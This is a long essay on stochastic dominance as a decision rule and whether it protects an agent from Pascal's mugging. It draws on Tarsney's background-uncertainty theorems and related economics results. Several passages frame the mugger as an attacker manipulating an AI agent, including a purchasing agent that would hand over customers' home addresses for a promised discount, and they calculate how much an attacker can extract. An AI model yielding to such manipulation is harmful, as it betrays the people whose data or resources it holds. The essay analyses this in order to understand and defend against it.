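An agent that applies stochastic dominance compares only the chances of reaching each payoff. It never multiplies p by a, so an attacker can't make up for a small credence with a large promise in the usual way. The comparison also works when an expected value is infinite or undefined.

### The definition

Write Pr(O ≥ x) for the probability that option O yields a payoff of at least x. Option O stochastically dominates option Q if

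Pr(O ≥ x) ≥ Pr(Q ≥ x) for every payoff x, and

Pr(O ≥ x) > Pr(Q ≥ x) for at least one x.

Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $0, both have a one-half chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket has any chance of paying $2. The Tails ticket therefore stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

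Statewise dominance is stricter, requiring an option to do at least as well as its rival in every state of the world and better in at least one. The Tails ticket fails that test. Razdan's agent used this test, which couldn't rank paying against refusing. That left open whether stochastic dominance could rank them, since it ranks some pairs that statewise dominance doesn't, such as the two tickets.

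### Why almost every theory accepts it

As Russell explains in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, the principle that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option combines two simpler ideas. The first is that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The second is that two options offering the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good. A third ticket that pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails would be better than the Heads ticket, because it pays more on heads and the same on tails. It would also be exactly as good as the Tails ticket, because it offers the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The Tails ticket must therefore be better than the Heads ticket too. When payoffs are real numbers, one can construct such a third option whenever one option stochastically dominates another.

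Tarsney also gives a less formal argument. If somebody defends a dominated option by pointing to how well it might turn out, the dominating option is at least as likely to turn out that well. Expected utility theory satisfies stochastic dominance, and so do its best-known rivals, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent be more cautious than expected utility allows. Prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, originally permitted violations. Largely for that reason, a revised version that rules them out has replaced it.

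The remaining disputes mostly concern outcomes that an agent cannot rank. Russell describes a writer who wants good coffee and a quiet room and can't say which matters more. One café offers both two-thirds of the time but is otherwise shut, which ruins her day. Another offers both a third of the time, only coffee a third of the time and only quiet a third of the time. For every outcome, the first café is at least as likely to provide something as good, so it dominates on the usual definition. Yet if finding the first café shut is bad enough, she should go to the second. Russell fixes this by comparing the chances of reaching sets of outcomes instead of single ones. The first café no longer dominates, because only the second is certain to provide coffee or quiet.

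Francis and Gustafsson defend the principle in another such case in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in poetry is offered two gambles on the same coin toss. The first gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The second reverses these and adds a dollar to each salary. However the coin lands, the person won't prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's. Dominance still favours the second gamble, and Francis and Gustafsson think that is right because the two gambles are equally good for fulfilment and the second is better for money. In a mugging, every payoff is an ordinary number, so neither complication arises.

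### The much stronger proposal

So far the principle only rules options out. Tarsney proposes a stronger principle for rational choice under uncertainty, the stochastic dominance rule, on which an option is permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. He calls this view "radically revisionary" and knows of only one earlier advocate, Manski (2011). Anyone who wants dominance to replace expected value needs the stronger rule, because an agent that merely avoids dominated options can go on maximising expected value and be mugged as before.

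The rule leaves many choices undecided. When expected values are finite, an option must have a higher expected value to dominate another, but a higher expected value isn't enough. Tarsney admits that, on its own, the rule does not require an agent to save 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 rather than 10 lives with probability 0.51. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't require it either, since an agent can satisfy them and still prefer any option to any other that does not dominate it. Tarsney responds that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes many more options dominant than one would expect.

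Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls fully replacing expected value with stochastic dominance "absurd" and would keep dominance as a backup for choices where expected values fail. The backup would not help an agent facing the mugger, because paying and refusing both have finite expected values and the agent would never use it.

### Applying the rule to the offer

As before, the mugger demands c and promises a, and the agent has credence p that the promise will be kept. Suppose that a > c and 0 < p < 1, and, for now, that nothing else affects the agent's payoff. If the agent refuses, it gets 0 for certain. If it pays, it gets a − c with probability p and −c otherwise.

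| Payoff x | Chance of at least x if the agent refuses | Chance of at least x if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| −c or less | 1 | 1 |
| above −c, up to 0 | 1 | p |
| above 0, up to a − c | 0 | p |
| above a − c | 0 | 0 |

Neither paying nor refusing dominates the other, because refusing guarantees that the agent keeps c, while only paying can yield a. The rule therefore permits both.

The product p × a does not appear in the table. If an attacker demands 5 units and the agent's credence that the attacker will deliver is one in a trillion, the agent may refuse whether the attacker promises 10 trillion units or 3↑↑↑↑3.

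Threats give the same result. If the agent refuses, it loses an amount a with probability p. If it pays, it loses c for certain, assuming that payment removes the danger. The agent is more likely to lose nothing if it refuses, but more likely to lose no more than c if it pays, so neither option dominates. But if the agent thinks the stranger is at least as likely to carry out the threat after receiving the money as after a refusal, refusing dominates and the rule forbids paying.

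The same rule also permits an agent to refuse excellent offers. If the agent is 99.9 percent sure that a stranger will give it a million units in return for 5, it may still refuse. It may also accept terrible offers. Suppose the stranger asks for 5 units and promises only 10, and the agent's credence that the stranger will deliver is again one in a trillion. The expected value of paying is almost exactly −5, so an expected-value maximiser would refuse. The stochastic dominance rule permits paying, because only paying offers any chance of ending up ahead. An agent with no other rule to guide it could therefore fall for a mugging that would fail against an expected-value maximiser, the kind of agent that Pascal's Mugging was designed to exploit.

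### Larger prizes than any mugger's

The stochastic dominance rule never requires an agent to pay for a promised finite reward, and Tarsney's other cases show that the same is true of an infinite one. In one version of Pascal's wager, the agent can have 10 units for certain, or give up 1 for a 1 percent chance of an infinite reward and otherwise have 9. Maximizing expected value requires taking the wager, but the stochastic dominance rule permits either choice because only the safe option guarantees at least 10.

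The St. Petersburg game, whose prize doubles with every toss before the first head, gives the same result. An expected-value maximiser must choose it over a certain 100. The game has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying at least 100, but in those cases it pays 128 or more, which the certain 100 never does. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so the rule permits both.

Tarsney then adds a third option, the same game with every prize increased by 1. Both games have infinite expected value, so expected value permits either one and still forbids the certain 100. The improved game dominates the original, so the stochastic dominance rule forbids the original and permits the other two options. The rule is therefore not simply a more lenient version of expected value. Similarly, when two muggers ask for the same sum and promise the same reward, but one is more believable, the agent may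 pay the more believable one or refuse both, but it may not pay the other.

Small changes can remove such a ranking. Sempere considers one game that pays 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a second that pays twice as much. The second game dominates the first. If the first game's smallest prize rises from 1 to 100, neither dominates the other, although Sempere would still choose the second.

### What it means to resist the attack

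Saying that a decision rule resists Pascal's mugging could mean that the rule forbids paying, that it permits refusing, or that an agent following it will refuse. The table shows only that the rule permits refusing.

Stochastic dominance could forbid paying the mugger only if refusing dominated paying, and that can't happen while the agent gives the promise any credence and the promised payoff exceeds the demand. An agent can respect dominance and still be fanatical. An expected-value maximiser with unbounded payoffs, for example, pays the mugger without choosing a dominated option. Buchak's risk-weighted theory also satisfies stochastic dominance, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is fanatical too if utility has no upper or lower limit and any increase in probability, however small, counts for something.

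Whether the agent refuses depends on the tie-break rule it uses to choose among unranked options. If it breaks ties by expected value, it will still hand over the money.

Tarsney's intuition is that taking long shots is "rationally optional" rather than irrational, and he wants a theory that supports this. That may be enough for a philosopher asking whether Pascal had to hand over his wallet. But someone responsible for an AI agent that strangers can talk to needs to know what the agent will do, and a theory that permits both paying and refusing doesn't settle that.

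### A stricter test for cautious agents

First-order dominance makes no assumption about how an agent feels about risk, so it leaves many options unranked. Economists also have a version for cautious agents, called second-order stochastic dominance, which might be expected to favor refusing.

Under the standard definition, given in *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017), one option dominates another in the second order if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that never falls as payoffs rise and is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. A guaranteed payoff of 3, for example, dominates a coin toss for 0 or 6 in the second order but not in the first. As *Beyond Expectations* (2024) notes, dominance at each order implies dominance at the next, so a second-order rule forbids everything that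 the first-order rule forbids, and more. Second-order dominance is also practical enough for machine learning, where *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to choose actions for systems that learn from rewards, with the aim of reducing the spread of the results they learn from.

An equivalent test uses targets. Pick any target payoff and work out how far each option falls short of it on average, counting a result above the target as no shortfall. An option dominates in the second order if its average shortfall is no greater than its rival's for every target, and smaller for some target. Two targets are enough to settle the mugging:

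- For a target of 0, refusing never falls short, while paying falls short by (1 − p) × c on average. Paying therefore does not dominate.
- For a target of a − c, refusing always falls short by a − c. Paying falls short by a with probability 1 − p, which averages (1 − p) × a. The shortfall from refusing is larger by (a − c) − (1 − p) × a = p × a − c.

Refusing can therefore dominate only if p × a is no greater than c. With a demand of 5, a promise of 10 trillion and a credence of one in a trillion, refusing falls short of the higher target by 5 units more on average than paying does, so neither option dominates. Second-order dominance does forbid paying if the stranger promises only 10. But it permits both paying and refusing whenever p × a exceeds c, which is exactly when an expected-value maximiser pays.

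Third-order and higher stochastic dominance can't rank the two options either when p × a exceeds c. Each higher order considers a narrower class of utility functions, but every class includes those of a risk-neutral agent, who would pay, and of agents cautious enough to refuse. One option can dominate the other only if these agents agree.

### Demands that cost the agent nothing

Every result so far assumes that c is greater than 0. If c is 0, the agent loses nothing by complying. Refusing still yields 0, while complying yields a with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both options are certain to yield at least 0, and only complying has a chance of yielding more. Complying therefore dominates, and the rule requires it, however small p is. The attacker doesn't need to promise an enormous payoff, because a promise of one unit is enough.

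In Tarsney's version of the wager where the agent gives up nothing by accepting, it chooses between a certain 10 and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of 10 and a 1 percent chance of an infinite reward. The stochastic dominance rule and expected value both require the agent to take the gamble, which seems right because it is like a free lottery ticket. But if accepting lowers the payoff by a millionth of a unit, the stochastic dominance rule again permits the agent to refuse, at least before the calculation includes uncertainty about everything else.

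Tarsney does not apply this to attacks on machines, and the consequence for AI systems described here is an inference from the definition, not a published result. The cost c is what the agent loses by its own measure, which may omit something its owners care about. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent the sole goal of saving money on parts, and a stranger promises it a discount in return for the customers' home addresses. The goal doesn't include privacy, so c is zero. If the agent gives the promise even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept, disclosure dominates and the agent may not refuse under the rule. In Razdan's version of the attack, the attacker had to outbid the value that the agent placed on its secret, but this agent places no value on keeping the addresses private.

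The inference holds only if complying costs exactly nothing and the agent thinks the discount is more likely if it complies. If sending the addresses takes computing time that the agent's goal counts as an expense, the agent is permitted to refuse. It is also permitted to refuse if it sees some chance that a leak will lead to a lawsuit that drains the parts budget, because refusing is then more likely to leave it no worse off. An agent with a detailed model of the world would probably find some small cost in almost anything a stranger asked for. But the customers' privacy would then depend on an incidental expense, and even that would only permit the agent to refuse, not require it to.

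Stochastic dominance does not create this weakness. An expected-value maximiser would also disclose the addresses, and so would an agent with a bounded utility function that rises with every saving. An agent that treats very small probabilities as zero might decline, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the simplest forms of that policy can violate dominance principles. Declining a chance of a gain when there is nothing to lose is one such violation. If the designers want the agent to be able to refuse, they can include the customers' privacy in its goal, so that it counts disclosure as a loss.

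## How uncertainty about everything else strengthens the rule

On its own, the stochastic dominance rule lets an agent turn down a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives in favour of a 51 percent chance of saving 10. That is too permissive for a rule meant to replace expected value. Tarsney replies that nobody makes such a choice in isolation, because how well things turn out also depends on much that the agent can't influence and doesn't know. Once the agent accounts for this uncertainty, the gamble with the higher expected value often becomes dominant, though much less readily if it is a long shot. The later version of the paper, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, is titled *Expected Value, to a Point*.

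### Adding the rest of the world

Tarsney gives the everyday example of a young woman choosing an investment fund for her retirement account. She cares only about her total wealth at retirement, which is the value of her shares in the fund plus everything else she will own by then. She is unsure about both. Her uncertainty about everything else is background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about value that is independent of the present choice and added to whatever the choice yields.

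Independence means that neither her choice of fund nor the fund's performance is evidence about the rest of her wealth. The assumption fails if she works for a bank and buys bank shares. Additivity means that her total is the sum of what the fund yields and the rest of her wealth. The main requirement is that when two outcomes differ only in what the choice yields, or only in background, the part that differs determines which outcome is better. Value doesn't have to come in natural units.

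For an agent that wants the world to contain as much good as possible, the background is all the value in the universe apart from the effects of this one choice. Tarsney describes it with a density curve, β. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the background lies between them.

### A gamble that becomes dominant

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with even odds of causing one death or saving two lives. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 lives. Without background uncertainty, neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the gamble could turn out better or worse than doing nothing.

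With the background included, the curve for the agent's total payoff is β if it does nothing. The curve for the gamble is the sum of two copies of β at half the height, one for each result. One copy is shifted two units to the right, for the lives saved, and the other is shifted one unit to the left, for the death.

To see which option dominates, pick any total x and ask how the gamble changes the chance of reaching it. The gamble helps if it saves two lives and the background would otherwise have fallen short of x by no more than 2. It hurts if it causes a death and the background was at least x but less than x + 1. The change in the chance of reaching x is therefore

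0.5 × Pr(x − 2 ≤ background < x) − 0.5 × Pr(x ≤ background < x + 1).

The stretch where the gamble helps is twice as wide as the stretch where it hurts, and together they cover a length of 3. If the height of β never changes by more than a factor of 2 over that length, the wider stretch always contains more probability. The gamble then raises the chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates.

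If the curve has a single peak, problems could arise only to the left of it. The curve is rising there, so the narrow stretch, where the gamble hurts, is taller than the wide stretch, where it helps. To the right of the peak, the stretch where the gamble helps is both wider and taller.

The table uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from the peak. Its formula, when centred on zero, is β(x) = (1/(2ρ)) × e^(−|x|/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the background. Here ρ is 10, so the height changes by a factor of at most 1.35 over a length of 3.

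| Total payoff x | Chance of at least x if the agent does nothing | Chance of at least x if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Doing nothing was attractive because it guaranteed that the agent would not end below zero. With this background uncertainty, an agent that does nothing ends below zero half the time, and taking the gamble makes that slightly less likely.

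### The two theorems

Tarsney generalises the example with one condition that is enough for dominance and another that dominance can't do without. Both start from the advantage that option O has over option Q before the background is added:

D(x) = Pr(O ≥ x) − Pr(Q ≥ x)

Write ∫D⁺ for the area under D where it is positive, which is O's upside, and ∫D⁻ for the size of the area where it is negative, which is O's downside. Upside minus downside is the difference in expected value. Let L be the distance between the lowest and highest payoffs at which D is not zero, and let R be the largest ratio between the heights of β at any two points less than L apart. The Sufficiency Theorem is:

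If ∫D⁺ / ∫D⁻ > R, then O stochastically dominates Q.

Tarsney sketches the proof as follows. If the background is y, option O brings the total to x exactly when O itself yields at least x − y. Choosing O over Q therefore changes the chance of reaching x by

∫ β(y) × D(x − y) dy.

This is positive at every x if the upside is more than R times the downside, because β never gives the downside more than R times the weight it gives the upside. If β were flat over the relevant stretch, the upside would only have to exceed the downside, which means O would only need the higher expected value.

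In the gamble above, the upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The ratio is 2 and L is 3, which gives the condition already found. The theorem also applies to the choice between saving 1,000 lives and saving 10. Trying to save 1,000 has a disadvantage of 0.01 on payoffs up to 10 and an advantage of 0.5 on payoffs from 10 to 1,000. Its upside is 495 and its downside is 0.1, a ratio of 4,950. With a Laplace background that has 95 percent of its probability within 500 lives of zero, R is 400. The ratio is higher than that, so the rule requires the agent to try to save the 1,000.

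The Necessity Theorem limits this effect:

If O stochastically dominates Q, then max D(x) > max ∫ D⁻(x − y) × β(y) dy.

The left side is O's largest advantage at any payoff before the background is added. The right side is the largest loss that O's downside causes at any total after the background is added. O's gain at any total is an average of D⁺, weighted by β, so it can't exceed the largest value of D⁺. If the loss at some total is at least as large as that value, O lowers the chance of reaching that total and can't dominate.

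In a mugging with demand c, promise a and credence p, paying has an advantage of p on payoffs from 0 up to a − c, and a disadvantage of 1 − p on payoffs from −c up to 0. The theorem then becomes:

The rule can require paying only if p > (1 − p) × M,

where M is the largest probability that β gives to any stretch of length c. The promise a does not appear, so an agent whose credence is too low need never pay, whatever the mugger offers. The same inequality limits the demand that the rule can oblige an agent to meet.

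The agent's credence therefore only has to fall below a fixed threshold and stay there, whereas under expected value it had to fall as fast as the promise grew. Tarsney estimates this threshold for a choice between saving a few lives for certain and taking a tiny chance of saving astronomically many. It is roughly the number of lives saved for certain divided by the width of the middle half of the agent's background distribution. With 10 certain lives and a width of a billion lives, the threshold is around 10⁻⁸.

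### Tails and scale

How closely the rule follows expected value depends on two features of the background.

One factor is the scale of the background distribution β. Stretching β sideways makes it flatter, which brings R closer to 1, so a smaller surplus of upside over downside is enough. For a Laplace background, R is e^(L/ρ), where L is the range of payoffs at stake and ρ is the scale parameter. If the middle half of the background is ten times as wide as L, R is about 1.15.

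The other is its tails, the parts of the curve far from the centre. Tarsney calls a background large-tailed if the steepness of β relative to its height, |β′(x)| / β(x), never exceeds some finite number. A Laplace distribution only just qualifies, because its tails fall at a constant proportional rate. A normal distribution does not, because its proportional rate of fall increases without limit farther from the centre.

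When the background is normal with a standard deviation of 100, the gamble on one death or two lives improves the agent's chance of reaching any ordinary total. But about 48 standard deviations below the centre, the curve becomes so steep that the stretch where the gamble hurts contains more probability than the stretch where it helps. The gamble therefore slightly raises the chance of a total that bad, and one such total is enough to prevent dominance. The chance of the background being that low is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so a rule meant to stop tiny probabilities from dictating choices is extremely sensitive to some of them.

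### Ordinary gambles and long shots

In his numerical examples, Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution for the background uncertainty, with a scale of about 167 lives, which puts 95 percent of the probability within 500 lives of zero. He thinks this is far too narrow for anyone who cares about the whole world, and chooses it to show how little uncertainty the argument needs.

Tarsney's ordinary gamble causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. The long-shot version saves 2,000 lives instead of two. His text limits p to at most 0.0005 in the long-shot version, but the threshold he reports is higher than that, so it makes sense only without the limit. The table gives the value that p must exceed before the agent has to take the gamble. The last row uses a Cauchy distribution instead of the Laplace, with the same 95 percent interval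 but much heavier tails.

| Rule and background | p needed to save 2 | p needed to save 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Dominance, Laplace | 0.25226 | 0.0030 |
| Dominance, Cauchy | 0.25969 | 0.0095 |

The rule is almost as strict as expected value for the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot it requires a probability twelve times as high as expected value does with the Laplace background, and nearly 38 times as high with the Cauchy. Raising the prize further barely changes the rule's threshold. If the long shot could save two million lives, expected value would require taking it at a probability of 0.00000025, while the Laplace threshold would still be about 0.0030.

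Heavier tails make the rule more lenient because a small loss matters more near the centre of the Cauchy distribution. The two curves have the same 95 percent interval, but the middle half of the Cauchy distribution is about a third as wide as that of the other curve.

Background uncertainty also removes two embarrassing verdicts. Without it, the rule lets an agent refuse to pay 5 units for a 99.9 percent chance of a million, and lets it pay 5 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10. With a Laplace background whose scale is just 1 unit, the agent must pay in the first case and must not pay in the second. The rule can therefore forbid paying a mugger, but only when an expected-value maximiser would also refuse, because no background can make an option dominate a rival with a higher expected value.

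### The result from economics

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently found the same effect. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that for any two gambles X and Y with finite expected values, if X's is higher, there is some independent random quantity Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. Adding further independent noise never undoes the dominance. For any finite list of such gambles with different expected values, a single Z can make each gamble dominate all those with lower expected values.

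The proof starts from the fact that X, having the higher expected value, must on average have the better chance of reaching a payoff. Widely spread noise averages over many payoffs, so adding it gives X the better chance of reaching totals near any given value. The hard part is finding one noise distribution that works for every total. Pomatto and colleagues start with normally distributed noise and add a random number of further independent terms. That number is usually zero, so the noise is almost indistinguishable from normal, but the occasional extra terms make its tails thick enough for this.

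The amounts can be ordinary. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, they construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 and 99 percent of its weight on a normal curve. They regard this as a plausible size for the risk people already bear from unemployment or changes in house prices. Anyone with that particular background risk who respects dominance must accept the coin toss, however cautious they are.

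Paying the mugger has a higher expected value once p × a exceeds c, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that paying is then dominant given the agent's actual background uncertainty. It provides a suitable Z for each pair of gambles, and a more extreme pair may need a wider Z. Receiving an offer doesn't widen the agent's uncertainty about the world. Whatever that uncertainty is, the Necessity Theorem implies that at some credences no promise can make paying dominant.

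Pomatto and colleagues derive another consequence that threatens the agent. Suppose it gives every gamble a score, never scores a dominated gamble higher than the one that dominates it, gives a guaranteed unit a score of 1, and scores two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate scores. Then each score must equal the gamble's expected value, at least among gambles without extremely heavy tails. If X has a higher expected value than Y, there is some independent noise Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z, so X + Z must score at least as high as Y + Z. Subtracting Z's score from both shows that X scores at least as high as Y. An agent that chooses by such scores pays the mugger. The stochastic dominance rule avoids this because it doesn't assign scores and leaves some pairs of gambles unranked.

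### Methuselah's box

The argument implies that whether an agent must take a risk to save lives nearby can depend on how unsure it is about the welfare of creatures in distant galaxies that it will never affect. Tarsney uses a story to try to make this consequence less strange.

Methuselah is the only sentient being there will ever be, and he has one choice to make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 percent chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation. Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible, and long-run averages are no reason to gamble because Methuselah chooses only once.

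Methuselah is now also given a magic box. After he chooses, it will draw a number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years, and add that many years to his total. If the total is negative, he gets that many years of unhappy life instead. The option that guaranteed him 100 happy years now gives him a 50 percent chance of at least that many, while the gamble gives him a 50.2 percent chance. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so Tarsney concludes that he now has to gamble.

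The box has to be wide for this to work. At a scale of 1,000 years, neither option dominates.

Tarsney then replaces the box with the rest of the universe. Alice is a utilitarian who can do good worth 100 happy years for certain, or take a 10 percent chance of doing good worth 1,500. Her beliefs about total welfare elsewhere have the same shape as the box's distribution. Since a utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever they live, her position is the same as Methuselah's. Bob has a more ordinary morality that recognizes several kinds of reasons, but if he can place his options on one scale and is equally uncertain about the rest, the argument applies to him too.

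This argument is convincing for agents who care about total value, but less so for a donor who wants to be sure that her own gift helps somebody. She judges an option by the difference it makes, and her gift makes no difference to distant galaxies. She would therefore still give up a guarantee by gambling. Tarsney would have to show that she is wrong to care about that guarantee, and the story of the box doesn't show this.

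The rule's verdict also depends, awkwardly, on whether Methuselah sees inside the box before he chooses. If he did, he would know his background exactly, and the rule would again permit both options, whatever number he saw. He knows this beforehand, yet the rule requires him to gamble as long as he hasn't looked. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility levels off can also choose differently when its background changes, so this dependence isn't unique to dominance. But it is still a real drawback, and Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts dependence on remote events, even in ancient Egypt, against theories that reject fanaticism.

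### Evidence for a wide background

Tarsney thinks it is nearly indisputable that agents who care about the whole world face wide background uncertainty. About 10¹¹ humans and, by his figures, more than 10²¹ vertebrates have ever lived, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Nobody knows how many other planets are inhabited, if any. Other people's future choices add more uncertainty. If n such choices have similar, independent results, the spread of their combined value grows with the square root of n. He concludes that the middle half of the background distribution must span at least a billion lives' worth of value, and perhaps far more.

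The case for large tails is less straightforward. One argument is that thinner tails would require the agent to be absurdly confident. For extreme enough totals, it would have to think the universe vastly more likely to contain a given total value than one just a unit more extreme, despite having no evidence that distinguishes the two.

Another argument comes from cosmology. Tarsney uses an assumption, proposed by Vardanyan and two other cosmologists in 2009, that if the universe is finite, every curvature in a certain range is equally likely before any measurements are made. Less curvature means a larger universe. The probability that its volume exceeds v then falls only as v^(−2/3), so the universe is only a hundred times less likely to exceed a volume a thousand times larger. Measurements of curvature are too coarse to distinguish between enormous universes, so they barely change this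 tail. If larger universes contain proportionately more life, and that life might be good or bad on average, total value has very heavy tails in both directions.

With tails this heavy, the total also has no finite expected value, as in Wilkinson's model of spreading life, so expected value theory can't rank any options. Stochastic dominance still ranks them, in nearly the same order as the expected value of what each option itself yields.

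The last argument is that an agent unsure which background distribution is right should average the candidates, and any credence at all in a large-tailed candidate makes the average large-tailed. This guarantees only that R is finite. If the agent's credence in the large-tailed candidate is tiny and the other candidates are narrow, β may still be very steep between the centre and the tails, and R may be too large to be useful.

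None of the arguments can draw on observation at the extreme totals that matter. If an agent's background uncertainty followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a billion lives, totals one life apart would differ in probability by a factor of 2 only at around 7 × 10¹⁷ lives, hundreds of millions of standard deviations from the centre. No evidence could show whether the agent's beliefs should follow a normal or a Laplace curve that far out, yet for many gambles dominance depends on which curve they follow. Tarsney could disregard such remote totals, but he presents his view's lack of an arbitrary cut-off for small probabilities as an advantage.

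### Limits, correlation and infinity

An agent with narrower concerns may have a background without large tails. If that background has a lowest possible value, paying c creates a chance of ending below it, while refusing does not. Paying therefore can't dominate refusing, however widely the background spreads above that value. Tarsney thinks that even someone who cares only about their own village should not rule out any total value, because only impossible claims, and perhaps ones that observation has directly contradicted, deserve a credence of zero. He admits that this is controversial.

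Correlation is a more serious problem, because much of the uncertainty that makes the background wide also affects the value of the choice. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that shrimp can suffer and that they feel nothing. A reform in shrimp farming would yield a net gain of 2 if they can suffer and a loss of 1 if they can't. These are the same odds and payoffs as in the gamble on one death or two lives. But if shrimp can suffer, the world is also far worse, perhaps by 10¹⁵ units. If the agent's other uncertainty spans only a billion or so, the two possible backgrounds hardly overlap. Near the centre of the better background, almost all the probability comes from worlds in which shrimp feel nothing and the reform is a loss. The reform therefore lowers the chance of reaching a total near that centre, but raises the chance of reaching one near the centre of the worse background, so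 neither option dominates.

The agent can handle this correlation by treating only the independent part of its uncertainty as background, but that part may be much narrower than Tarsney's billion lives. Pascal's mugging probably involves a similar correlation. If a stranger really has magic powers from outside the Matrix, the universe is very different from what the agent supposed and may already contain far more value. In most worlds with ordinary totals, then, he is lying and paying only loses c, which makes it harder for paying to dominate.

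The universe may also be infinite, a possibility that Tarsney takes seriously but doesn't fully resolve. If it already contains infinite value, a choice with finite effects may make no difference to the total. Stochastic dominance can still guide the agent if it has some credence that the universe is finite. Suppose two options each leave a 45 percent chance of an infinitely good world and a 45 percent chance of an infinitely bad one. In the remaining 10 percent, one option yields 10 and the other yields 11. Both expected values are undefined, but the option that yields 11 dominates. When the chances of the infinite outcomes are the same for both options, the agent can ignore them and compare the finite outcomes.

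That preserves the earlier results, but the decision then depends entirely on the finite part, so someone nearly certain that the universe is infinite would be acting on the very small probability that it is finite. It also treats all infinitely good worlds as equally good, which few people believe. Tarsney would prefer a theory that can rank infinite worlds, though there is no agreed theory of that kind, and points out that dominance could use even a ranking without numbers.

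Tarsney defends a wide background but recognises that it could make the rule too demanding. The wider the background, the closer the rule comes to expected value, and the smaller the probabilities on which it can require an agent to act. He thinks the main intuitive worry is that the rule will require gambles with odds of one in a billion or worse. He would accept that result, because he considers the case for dominance much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles, and would conclude that these long shots are better justified than people realised. But that justification is only as strong as the case for the background's width, tails and independence. An agent that counts more uncertainty as background, so that the rule can settle more of its everyday choices, also has to accept more long shots, possibly including a mugger's offer.

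## How much an attacker can still obtain

An agent that follows the stochastic dominance rule may refuse any mugger's demand if nothing else affects its payoff. Once it takes into account wide, large-tailed uncertainty about its payoff from other sources, it must meet some demands. The largest demand it must meet depends on its credence that the mugger will keep the promise and on the scale of that background uncertainty. If the promised reward is already very large, increasing it hardly changes this limit.

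### The largest payment the agent must make

Suppose the agent already has c in hand. It can keep c for certain or swap it for a chance p of receiving a, and either way it also gets the background. Let F(x) be the probability that the background falls below x. An agent that keeps c ends below x with probability F(x − c). An agent that pays ends below x with probability p × F(x − a) + (1 − p) × F(x). Paying dominates if the second figure is never higher than the first and is lower for some x. Rearranging gives

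p × [F(x) − F(x − a)] ≥ F(x) − F(x − c) for every x, and > for at least one x.

The left side is the chance that the reward lifts the agent's total from below x to at least x. The right side is the chance that keeping c would have done so.

The following steps are a derivation from this condition, not a published result. Let the promise grow without limit, so that F(x − a) shrinks to zero. The condition becomes

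F(x − c) / F(x) ≥ 1 − p.

For a Laplace background centred on zero, F(x) is ½ × e^(x/ρ) at every x below the centre, so the ratio there is always e^(−c/ρ). Above the centre it is higher. The condition therefore holds everywhere if e^(−c/ρ) is at least 1 − p, which means

c ≤ −ρ × ln(1 − p).

This is the most the rule can require the agent to pay, though it permits larger payments. When p is small, this maximum is almost exactly p × ρ.

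Tarsney reports that if an agent has a 1 percent chance of an infinite reward and a Laplace background with a scale of 1,000, the most it must pay is slightly more than 10. This matches the formula, which gives −1,000 × ln(0.99) = 10.05. The ceiling is about half of what Tarsney's Necessity Theorem alone would allow, because that theorem only rules out some payments and does not show that the rest are compulsory.

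A theorem from economics leads to the same formula and extends it to finite promises. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, measure the size of a background by how steeply its density can rise in proportion to its height. The gentler the steepest rise, the larger the size, which for a Laplace distribution is ρ. They prove that accepting a gamble with net result X dominates declining it if X has a positive expected value and the expected value of e^(−X/s) is at most 1, where s is the size of the background. For a mugging with a Laplace background, this test is

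p × e^(−(a − c)/ρ) + (1 − p) × e^(c/ρ) ≤ 1,

and solving for c gives

c ≤ −ρ × ln(1 − p × (1 − e^(−a/ρ))).

The table applies this to Tarsney's example, with p at 0.01 and ρ at 1,000.

| Promise a | Limit on payment under expected value | Largest payment dominance requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.34 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10.05 |

When the promised reward is small compared with ρ, expected value and stochastic dominance nearly agree. Once the reward is several times ρ, promising more gains the attacker almost nothing under stochastic dominance, because the reward would already lift the agent above nearly every total it might otherwise have reached. Under expected value, the attacker can keep obtaining more by promising more.

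The same limit applies to threats when the background is symmetrical. If the agent expects to lose an amount *a* with probability *p* unless it pays, and paying removes the danger, the calculation is mirrored, using the right tail of the background instead of the left.

### Five dollars

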